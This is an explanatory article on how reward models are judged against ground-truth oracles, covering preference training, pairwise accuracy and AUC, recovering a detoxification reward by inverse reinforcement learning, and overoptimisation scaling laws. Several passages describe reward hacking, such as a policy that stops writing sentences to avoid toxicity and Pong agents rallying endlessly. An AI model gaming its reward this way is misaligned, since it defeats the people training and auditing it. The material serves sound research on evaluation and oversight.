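# Reward model accuracy against a ground-truth oracle

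## What an oracle is and how agreement with it is measured

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. Developers use it in place of human judgement when training language models. People compare a limited number of outputs, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against those predictions, which cost almost nothing to produce. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its success depends on how well the reward model predicts what people want. Researchers commonly test this by comparing its judgements with those of an oracle, a reference the experimenter takes as correct, and reporting how often the two agree. The oracle is also called the gold, golden or ground-truth reward.

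### Training a reward model and optimising against it

Most reward models begin as language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction, in which developers take a pretrained model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. The training data are comparisons in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. This is easier than writing an ideal answer and more reliable than scoring each output.

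A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects such choices to scores. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring output y₁ to output y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r the reward. Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better output a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Training adjusts r until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

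loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred output) − r(x, rejected output))

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves it unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point, and developers have to set it by convention. For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged zero.

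Developers use a reward model to get better outputs from a policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The simpler method is best-of-n: draw n outputs from the policy, score them all and keep the highest. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, but the selected outputs follow a new distribution. The standard measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one is the KL divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, then average over outputs drawn from the new distribution. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. The usual formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the divergence and gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. In numerical examples from *Theoretical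 guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the true divergence levels off as n increases, while the formula's value keeps rising.

Policy gradient methods change the policy itself. PPO, RLOO and GRPO, the three that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, name as examples, all sample outputs from the current policy, score them, and shift probability towards the outputs with higher reward. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, so that each output earns

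R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

On average, the second term equals β times the KL divergence. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give several reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. In their tasks it also kept the text coherent, since the reward concerned only style. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). A small β therefore lets the rewards move the policy far from π₀. Ziegler and colleagues let one of their policies move 10 nats. By the formula above, best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to move that far.

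### Why researchers substitute an oracle for people

Developers want to know whether optimising the reward has made the outputs better, as judged by the people whose preferences it should represent. They cannot ask people at every step. Each of Ziegler and colleagues' main training runs used two million outputs, while their largest reward models were trained on 60,000 human labels. Human answers also vary. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. When the reward model and a label disagree, an experimenter cannot easily tell which is wrong. If a computable function replaces the people, the experimenter can query it without limit, including on the finished policy's outputs, and any disagreement is by definition the reward model's error.

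The practice goes back at least to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agents learned from comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long, without seeing the true reward. Human contractors made the comparisons in some runs. In parallel runs, a program called a "synthetic oracle" chose the clip that had earned more of the task's true reward, or declared a tie if the rewards were equal. On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 synthetic comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained directly on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. They did better than synthetic ones on one task, a four-legged walking robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour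 an upright posture.

Knowing the true reward also let researchers find failures that they could not have detected from the learned reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the goal, and agents that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

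Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its log odds of "positive" as the true reward. The policy, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, was given an excerpt from a book and generated the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). A simulated labeller always chose the continuation that the classifier scored highest, and they trained the reward model only on these choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy reached nearly the same classifier score as a policy trained directly on the classifier, so the method could recover a known target from comparisons.

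Agreement with an oracle does not show that the oracle is a good target. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on 5,000 human comparisons, in which people were asked to reward "positive and happy" continuations, and another using the review classifier. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human comparisons in 77% of contexts. The classifier was a rather poor measure of what people meant by happy prose, although it worked well as an oracle for testing the method.

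Classifiers are still used as oracles. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, used a pretrained sentiment classifier as ground truth for film reviews. The experimenters chose a larger classifier than the default because they had found the default's rewards "somewhat inaccurate", so they were evidently checking the oracle against their own reading of the text.

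The oracles in the literature fall into five kinds:

- A known function, such as the score of a game. It is exact, but it exists only where somebody has already written the goal down.
- A classifier, for sentiment or toxicity for instance. It can judge any text and makes mistakes of its own.
- A larger reward model. Researchers train it on human comparisons, declare its scores to be the truth, and use it to label data for smaller reward models.
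- A checker of answers, for mathematics problems with a known result or programs with tests. Most uses of language models allow no such check.
- Human labels, in the form of votes, ratings or comparisons. They come nearest to the thing of interest and are the scarcest and least consistent.

Human comparisons give an order but no quantities, so Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a numerical true reward exists in such cases beyond the ranking the comparisons imply. This is one reason most measures of agreement are based on rankings.

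### Two measures of agreement

Let g(x, y) stand for the oracle's score. Pairwise accuracy takes two outputs y and y′ for the same prompt and asks whether the reward model puts them in the same order as the oracle. In the definition that Razin and colleagues use, it is the share of pairs for which

sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(g(x, y) − g(x, y′))

where the sign is +1, 0 or −1. For several prompts one averages over them. The figure depends on where the pairs come from. On-policy accuracy uses outputs drawn from the policy in training, and off-policy accuracy uses outputs from elsewhere, such as a public benchmark. Training calls on the reward model only for on-policy outputs, so a benchmark figure can mislead when its texts differ from what the policy writes.

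Classification accuracy applies when the reference sorts single outputs into two classes, say harmless and toxic. One chooses a threshold t, counts an output as harmless if r(x, y) ≥ t and as toxic otherwise, and computes

classification accuracy = (number of outputs whose class matches the reference label) / (number of outputs)

Suppose a reward model has scored six outputs for one prompt, and the oracle is a toxicity classifier that gives only a class:

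| Output | Reward | Oracle's class | Class at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | harmless | harmless |
| B | 1.4 | harmless | harmless |
| C | 0.9 | toxic | harmless |
| D | 0.3 | harmless | harmless |
| E | −0.6 | toxic | toxic |
| F | −1.8 | toxic | toxic |

With the threshold at zero, the reward model classifies five of the six outputs correctly, a classification accuracy of 83%. Its only mistake is C. Pairwise accuracy covers the nine pairs that contain one harmless and one toxic output. A and B each score higher than all three toxic outputs. D scores higher than E and F but lower than C. The model orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 89%.

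That figure leaves out the six pairs whose members belong to the same class. The oracle scores each of these as a tie, while the reward model ranks one output above the other. Under the strict sign-based definition, all six count as errors, and accuracy over the full fifteen pairs drops to 8/15, or 53%. Sriraman and Block count half an error when only one of the two rankings has a tie, which gives 11/15, or 73%. The reward model's scores are the same in all three calculations, so a reported pairwise accuracy against a two-class oracle means little without knowing how ties were counted. It is usually sensible to count only mixed pairs.

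Over mixed pairs, pairwise accuracy equals a much older statistic, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, start with the threshold above every score and lower it gradually. The vertical axis shows the share of harmless outputs that have passed the threshold so far, and the horizontal axis shows the share of toxic ones. Each harmless output that passes moves the curve up by 1/n₁, where n₁ is the number of harmless outputs. Each toxic one moves it right by 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of toxic outputs. Every step to the right adds a column to the area, of width 1/n₀ and of a height equal to the share of harmless outputs that have already passed, which are exactly those that outscore the toxic output in question. Summing the columns gives

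AUC = (number of mixed pairs in the right order) / (n₀ × n₁)

In the example, C passes when two of the three harmless outputs have passed, and E and F pass after all three. The area is 1/3 × (2/3 + 1 + 1) = 8/9, as before. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) states the same equality and adds that the AUC is undefined if either class is empty. When the reward model gives both members of a mixed pair the same score, the pair gets half credit. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces this convention to the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic of the 1940s.

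### Class balance, thresholds and sample size

Classification accuracy can be high for a function that has learned nothing. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected a million real conversations with chatbots and ran an automatic moderation tool over them, which flagged 54,427, about 5%. A reward model that called every conversation harmless would agree with the tool almost 95% of the time. But its AUC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing, because it would tie every pair of one flagged and one unflagged conversation.

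Experimenters can balance the test set so that a constant answer scores only 50%. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic sentences and reported a classification accuracy of 88.52%. However, this figure doesn't show how well the model would perform on the mix of outputs it meets in use. If it is right 88.5% of the time on each class and 5% of a policy's outputs are toxic, then of every 1,000 outputs it would flag about 44 of the 50 toxic ones and 109 harmless ones. About seven in ten flags would be false alarms, and its overall accuracy would still be 88.5%, below the 95% scored by calling every output non-toxic.

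The threshold can also make accuracy misleadingly low. Adding 3 to every reward in the table leaves the order, the AUC of 8/9 and the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but it puts all six outputs above zero, so classification accuracy falls to 50%. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so poor accuracy at a fixed threshold may reflect the threshold more than the reward model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a real case from a neighbouring field, where an "oracle" is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. On one yes-or-no task, such a system scored 0.50 in accuracy and 0.83 in AUC. It tended to answer "No", but the relative strength of its "Yes" and "No" still carried a good deal of information. Tuning the threshold on the test labels would raise the accuracy figure but overstate performance, so the tuning has to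 use separate data.

Finally, the precision of a measured accuracy depends on the number of test items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random draw from a much larger pool and gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n independent items as √(s(1 − s)/n). For 88.5% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.43 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 2.8 points either way (1.96 standard errors), from 85.7% to 91.3%. Halving the margin would take 2,000 items.

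Pairs need more caution than single sentences because they are seldom independent. For its sentiment experiment, *Direct Preference Optimization* sampled four completions per prompt and made six pairs from them. In a test set built this way, each output would appear in three of the prompt's six pairs, so one badly scored output could spoil all three. Miller recommends computing the standard error by cluster, which here means by prompt. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one.

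### The size of score differences

Both accuracies discard magnitudes. If every reward in the table were divided by a thousand, the reward model would still get eight of nine mixed pairs right, and five of six classes right at threshold zero.

Pairwise error doesn't change when the rewards are rescaled, which suits best-of-n because the highest-scoring output also stays the same. Sriraman and Block therefore argue for pairwise error over mean squared error, which changes when the rewards are multiplied by a constant. They prove that if the pairwise error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in win rate, the share of comparisons in which its output beats the starting policy's under the true reward. They also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in expected true reward, because an error on two outputs with nearly equal oracle scores lowers pairwise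 accuracy as much as an error on a pair where one output is excellent and the other disastrous.

Under policy gradient, the size of the reward model's scores matters too. If two outputs start equally likely and β is 1, the formula for the optimal policy makes the better output 20 times as likely as the worse one when the reward gap is 3, but leaves them almost equally likely when the gap is 0.003. The ranking is the same in both cases. Multiplying all the rewards by one constant corrects a difference in overall scale, but not uneven spacing. For example, a reward model may score absurd outputs far below sensible ones but barely separate the sensible ones that the policy actually produces. Pairwise accuracy does not measure the spread of rewards across the policy's outputs, which Razin and colleagues call reward variance.

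## A toxicity classifier as the oracle: recovering the reward behind a detoxified language model

Outsiders can usually see what a language model writes but not the reward model its developers trained it on. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed in 2000, tries to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises a given reward. Nobody can check the answer without knowing the original reward, so experimenters train a policy on a reward they choose and then try to recover that reward, as Joselowitz and colleagues did with a toxicity classifier.

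### The max-margin method

The experiments used the 70-million and 410-million-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open language models built for interpretability research. Both had already had supervised training on helpful and harmless conversations. The oracle was RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, trained to recognise toxicity using the human-labelled online comments in the Jigsaw dataset. PPO with a KL penalty then trained each Pythia model to produce text that the oracle scored as non-toxic.

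The recovery goes as follows:

1. The original and the detoxified policy complete the same prompts. The sampling temperature is zero, so each policy always produces its most likely continuation.
2. The experimenters build a reward model from the base language model in the usual way, but train only its final linear layer.
3. In each epoch the program draws 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic texts, scores them, and computes x = r(non-toxic text) − r(toxic text) for each pair.
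4. The loss is −x if x is positive and −2x if x is negative. A pair in the right order with a lead of three points contributes −3, and a pair in the wrong order by three points contributes +6, so mistakes weigh double.
5. An optimiser adjusts the linear layer to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats for up to 60 epochs.

The penalties described for the paper's actual runs are steeper than those in its formula. The penalty factor and the minimum margin were both 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. The loss as printed has no lowest value, because widening a correct gap always reduces it further, so the size of the recovered rewards depends partly on when training stops.

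The name "max-margin" comes from an older algorithm, which writes the reward as a weighted sum of features of the text. It looks for weights w such that

w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(other) + 1 for every other policy

where μ is a policy's average feature values. The 1 is arbitrary, because doubling the weights doubles the gap. The classical algorithm trains a new policy on each provisional reward and adds it to the list of alternatives that the expert has to beat. That would be very expensive with language models, so Joselowitz and colleagues used a single alternative, the policy from before detoxification. Their reward only has to tell two bodies of text apart, which is a much weaker demand than explaining why the expert beats every rival.

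The paper does not make entirely clear what the two bodies of text were in the successful runs. It describes the training pool as 1,500 labelled sentences from the Jigsaw data and gives the aim as learning from "perfect demonstrations". This suggests dataset sentences stood in for the outputs of an ideally detoxified policy. If so, the reward model learned largely from the human labels, and its accuracy is weaker evidence of what can be recovered from a real policy's behaviour.

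### Agreement with labels and agreement with the oracle

The dataset held 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic sentences. Joselowitz and colleagues used 750 of each for training and the remaining 500 for testing. The first version of the paper, from 2024, reported classification accuracies of 80.40% for the 70M model and 78.20% for the 410M model. The 2025 revision reported 84.15% and 88.52%, although its abstract gives the figure as "up to 85%". A single model's accuracy on 500 sentences must be a multiple of 0.2%. Neither revised figure is, so they are presumably averages over several runs.

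Recovery failed in the "poor" runs, where PPO had hardly changed the toxicity of the outputs and so left almost nothing to learn from. The 70M reward model classified all 500 test sentences as non-toxic, for an accuracy of 50%. The 410M model correctly classified 97.6% of the non-toxic sentences but only 18.4% of the toxic ones, for an accuracy of 58%.

The revised paper's appendix also breaks down the errors of the successful models, but the figures don't match the headline result. The 70M reward model got 99.2% of non-toxic and 50% of toxic sentences right, or 74.6% overall. The 410M model got 74.0% and 95.2% right, or 84.6% overall, which is close to the abstract's figure. Different thresholds would explain much of the gap. The smaller model gave non-toxic sentences an average reward of 11.06 and toxic ones 1.07, so a threshold of zero is far too low for it. If the scores in each class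 were roughly bell-shaped with the reported spreads, a threshold of 6 would give an accuracy of about 83%.

All of these accuracies compare the recovered reward with the dataset's labels, not with the oracle used to train the policy. The oracle also misclassifies some examples according to those labels, so a recovered reward can score higher than the oracle it is supposed to copy.

The two kinds of agreement constrain each other only loosely. Suppose two binary classifiers match the labels at rates a and b. They disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. Disagreement is greatest when their mistakes never coincide, and it is then (1 − a) + (1 − b). It is smallest when the more accurate one's mistakes are all shared by the other, and it is then |a − b|. Their agreement with each other therefore lies between

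a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|

Suppose that, on 100 sentences, the oracle matches 90 labels and the recovered reward matches 92. The recovered reward looks slightly better than the oracle, but the two could agree on as many as 98 sentences or as few as 82.

For the 410M model the appendix allows the actual case to be worked out. The recovered reward and the oracle put 72.0% of the test sentences in the same class. On 14.6% the recovered reward was right and the oracle wrong, which leaves 13.4% where it was the other way round. In sentences:

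| | Oracle right | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered reward right | 350 | 73 |
| Recovered reward wrong | 67 | 10 |

The oracle matched 417 of the 500 labels, or 83.4%, and the recovered reward matched 423, or 84.6%. At those rates, the two could have agreed with each other on 68.0% to 98.8% of the examples, so their actual agreement of 72.0% is near the bottom of the range. Two classifiers this accurate would agree on about 73% if their mistakes were independent. On this test, the recovered reward therefore agreed with the oracle no more often than an unrelated, equally accurate toxicity classifier would have.

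The oracle and the recovered reward also erred in opposite directions. The appendix figures imply that the oracle missed 77 of the 250 toxic sentences and flagged 6 harmless ones as toxic, while the recovered reward missed 12 and flagged 65. One test sentence told a Wikipedia editor to stop changing a page and ended with an insult. The oracle gave it a reward of 1.28, while the recovered reward was −8.74. Without the insult, the recovered reward was still negative, at −2.27.

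The ranking of the two recovered rewards may even depend on whether they are compared with the oracle or with the labels. According to the appendix, the reward recovered from the 70M model caught toxic content that the oracle missed on 8.0% of sentences. If those are the only sentences where it was right and the oracle was wrong, it agreed with the oracle on about 75% of sentences. That is more often than the larger model's reward did, even though the 70M model's reward scored ten points lower against the labels.

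The first version of the paper also compared the scores themselves and found a low correlation between recovered and original rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues concluded that correlation alone is not enough to judge a recovered reward. One would also expect a low correlation if the method had found a usable toxicity classifier that was different from the oracle.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

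Some of this gap cannot be closed by any method, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Researchers call this non-identifiability. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Z depends on the prompt alone. An observer who knew both policies' exact probabilities could therefore work out how much better one output is than another for the same prompt, but could not compare outputs across prompts. Without knowing β, the observer would not know the scale either. Classification accuracy applies one threshold to texts from many different prompts, so it partly tests something that behaviour leaves undetermined even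 in this ideal case.

A real observer has only a limited number of outputs from a partly optimised policy, so far more reward functions fit what they see. Joselowitz and colleagues compared checkpoints of the 70M reward model saved after each of 60 epochs. Eight had an F1 score above 0.80. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that belong in the class, and recall, the share of the class that was flagged.) These eight assigned very different rewards. Three mainly gave toxic sentences strongly negative scores, three mainly gave non-toxic sentences high scores, and two did neither to the same degree. Seven checkpoints from the poor runs also differed in their rewards, though all had an F1 of 0.69.

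Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because each checkpoint may represent a different human preference, and a practitioner can choose among them or average them. That argument suits a developer who wants a usable reward but is less convincing for an auditor. The policy was trained on one particular reward function, and the checkpoints differ only because the data did not determine which one. Successive checkpoints of one run are also unlikely to cover the full range of rewards that fit the data.

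Later work from the same group shows that a reward model can classify better than another yet match the oracle less closely. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gave extra weight to the pairs that the reward model got wrong or scored nearly equal. It also measured the distance between recovered and original scores with STARC, which subtracts each reward's mean, rescales the result to a common size, and adds up the remaining differences, so that 0 means identical apart from shift and scale. The best classifier of the six compared had an AUC of 0.922 and a distance of 0.822. Plain max-margin IRL had a lower AUC, 0.894, but was closer to the oracle, at 0.686. The smallest distance in the paper's table, 0.628, belongs to a variant that used the oracle-style labels to find its failures, although the text credits the method that finds failures without labels.

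Much closer recovery is possible. Beigi and colleagues trained policies on five known reward models, then had the recovering model pick out one response from the trained policy among four from the starting policy. The troublesome constant Z(x) cancels in this set-up. Measured against the original rewards, the recovered ones had pairwise accuracies between 83.8% and 87.8%. The recovered and original rewards also had an overlap of 89% to 93% in the responses they ranked in the top tenth, where a policy under training will end up.

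### A distribution over rewards

If many rewards fit, the results should include all of them and how plausible each is. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this with Bayesian statistics. It keeps the design of the earlier experiments: a RoBERTa toxicity classifier as the oracle, PPO to train the detoxified policy, and pairs of completions from before and after training. The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(y), where φ(y) is a fixed summary of the language model's internal state for the text y.

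Before seeing any pairs, the method treats every weight as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. It then assumes that the detoxified completion y⁺ beats the original completion y⁻ with the Bradley-Terry probability

σ(α θ · (φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)))

where α is a fixed constant. Weights that make the observed pairs likely become more plausible, and the result is a posterior, a probability distribution over rewards. Since the exact posterior cannot be calculated, Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

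They feed in the data in five rounds, starting each round from the previous round's posterior. They measure how far the posterior shrinks by the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 after single-round inference and −897 after five rounds. Pairwise accuracy hardly changed, at 75.97% with one round and 75.24% with five, while the AUC on single texts rose from 0.795 to 0.832.

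The drop in the log-determinant looks large because it is summed over all the weights. If the features have the 2,048 dimensions of that model's internal states, the average weight's variance fell by about 29%. In exact Bayesian inference the order of the data makes no difference, so five rounds must end in the same posterior as one round with all the pairs. Any difference comes from extra data or from the approximation. The approximation treats the weights as independent, which tends to understate uncertainty when features overlap and the data determine only a combination of their weights. A posterior can also shrink around a wrong answer if no weighted sum of the features matches the oracle. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards and fixed features are restrictive.

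The recovery worked better for toxicity than for helpfulness, where the oracle was a reward model trained to score helpful answers:

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| F1 on single texts | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| AUC on single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

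A bigger model helped a good deal with toxicity but very little with helpfulness. The 8B model's lower log-determinants are weak evidence that its reward is better identified, because a larger model has more weights to sum over. With 4,096 features, the 8B model's log-determinant for toxicity would correspond to a larger average variance per weight than the 1B model's.

Pairwise accuracy here counts a pair as correct when the recovered reward prefers the trained policy's completion, regardless of how the oracle would score the two completions. Before training, only 12% to 26% of continuations were toxic even on high-risk prompts, so many pairs must consist of two harmless texts. A perfect copy of the oracle would be marked wrong on some of these pairs, so the 75% accuracy may understate how well the reward was recovered.

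The posterior also lets an auditor check where the recovered reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts as an artificial shortcut and tried to tell the resulting completions from clean ones. Using the oracle's toxicity score was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58. The average recovered reward reached roughly 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the reward across the posterior reached 0.86 to 0.88. The plausible rewards therefore varied most on the tampered texts.

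They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, and take it as confirmation that the uncertainty is meaningful. Much of this correlation follows from the algebra. With a linear reward and independent weights, the variance for a text is the sum of its squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight. The features were centred on the training average, so unusual texts get a high variance almost automatically. The variance therefore flags unfamiliar text well, but it doesn't show whether the original policy's reward relied on a shortcut.

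### Retraining as the final test

The most demanding check is to train a new policy on the recovered reward and see whether it ends up like the original. Joselowitz and colleagues did this with 15 random seeds and measured how often the policies produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Policy | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the oracle | 6.71% ± 0.37 | 22.16% ± 1.16 |
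| Trained on a good recovered reward | 6.15% ± 1.02 | 22.29% ± 0.55 |
| Trained on a poor recovered reward | 16.51% ± 3.24 | 23.60% ± 0.46 |

The 70M result is persuasive. Training on the good recovered reward halved toxicity, as training on the oracle had, while training on the poor one left toxicity higher than before. The good reward's slight lead over the oracle is within the reported spread. The 410M result is weak evidence because training on the oracle itself lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points, so a policy barely changed by training would also have come close to the oracle's result.

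A reward model could pass this test without closely matching the oracle, because any competent toxicity classifier could have halved the 70M model's toxicity, even one whose errors were unrelated to the oracle's. Measuring only toxicity can also miss other differences between the policies. Beigi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge whether the original or retrained policy's outputs were better overall, with a 50% win rate meaning that it favoured neither. Their retrained policies won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons, while the starting policy won 18.2%. Across their five reward models, higher pairwise accuracy always went with a higher win rate, though the differences between neighbouring models were within the margin of error.

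Patel and colleagues found that retraining a language model on each reward revealed differences between methods with similar classification scores. A 360-million-parameter model produced toxic text 4% of the time when trained on the oracle, about 6% when trained on a reward from their failure-weighted method, and about 9% when trained on a reward from standard IRL.

Bou and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between rounds when they trained Llama-3.2-1B with PPO on the average reward from each of the five rounds. With rewards from the second round onward, the policies' toxicity fell about as much as with the oracle, and their continuations stayed fluent and on topic. The first-round reward led to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The policy avoided toxic words by no longer writing sentences, and one continuation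 was "Edit. And". If the single-round model in their accuracy comparison is the same kind of reward as the one that failed here, its pairwise accuracy would not have predicted the failure, since at 75.97% it was slightly higher than the accuracy after all five rounds.

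## A larger reward model as the oracle: agreement before and after optimisation

The fault in Bou and colleagues' first-round reward became apparent only once a policy was trained on it. To find where optimisation becomes harmful, an experimenter needs the oracle's score at many points during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got these scores by using a large reward model as the oracle, and many later experiments copy their design.

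### The experiment and its two curves

The oracle was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. The reward models under test had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that it used a much larger oracle because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that gap.

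The experiment ran as follows:

1. A policy wrote pairs of outputs for the same prompts. The oracle scored both, and the higher-scoring output always counted as the preferred one.
2. This gave 100,000 comparisons. The small reward models trained on up to 90,000 of them, and the other 10,000 served to measure their validation loss, the Bradley-Terry loss on unseen pairs.
3. Best-of-n or PPO optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model, in most runs without a KL penalty.
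4. The oracle scored the outputs at each stage, without influencing the optimisation.

At first both scores rose. Then the small reward model's score went on rising while the oracle's score fell, which is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas described the oracle's score well:

best-of-n: G(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: G(d) = d(a − b·log d)

G is the average oracle score minus the starting policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b are fitted to the data separately for each method and each reward model. (They are α and β in the paper, but here β is the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, a measures how fast optimisation raises the oracle score at the start, and b measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot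 be right very close to the starting policy.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), so halving b doubles the best attainable gain. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

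These formulas were chosen by trying several, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when n was extended to 60,000. The value of b decreased smoothly as reward models got larger. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit all sizes.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so KL divergence is not a meaningful scale for comparing the two methods. When oracle score was plotted against the small reward model's score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher oracle score. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher oracle score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

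### Validation loss as a predictor

Gao and colleagues also tested whether agreement before optimisation predicts the result after it. They hypothesised that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. They plotted validation loss against the oracle's score at best-of-1,000 and concluded that the results gave "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

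Even this modest support comes from a favourable case. All the reward models belonged to one family and learned from one noiseless oracle, and the validation pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. Such similar models probably make similar kinds of errors, so one with fewer errors on ordinary outputs would tend to have fewer on extreme ones. This may not hold for two reward models from different developers. Unlike pairwise accuracy, the validation loss also depends on the size of score differences.

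Reward models of every size needed at least about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Below that threshold, their oracle scores after optimisation were also low. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data instead of once made no difference.

### What later experiments added

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the oracle's scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a reward model has learned from M comparisons, no way of using it can gain more than

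σ √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and this caps what the data can reveal. The KL term limits how selective the policy can be. As long as KL is the smaller of the two, the maximum gain is proportional to √KL, which agrees with the nearly straight early part of Gao's best-of-n curve.

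To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then drew 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest oracle score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but √(log M) predicted significantly better for the two larger models. The pattern also held when noise made a third of the labels differ from the oracle's ranking.

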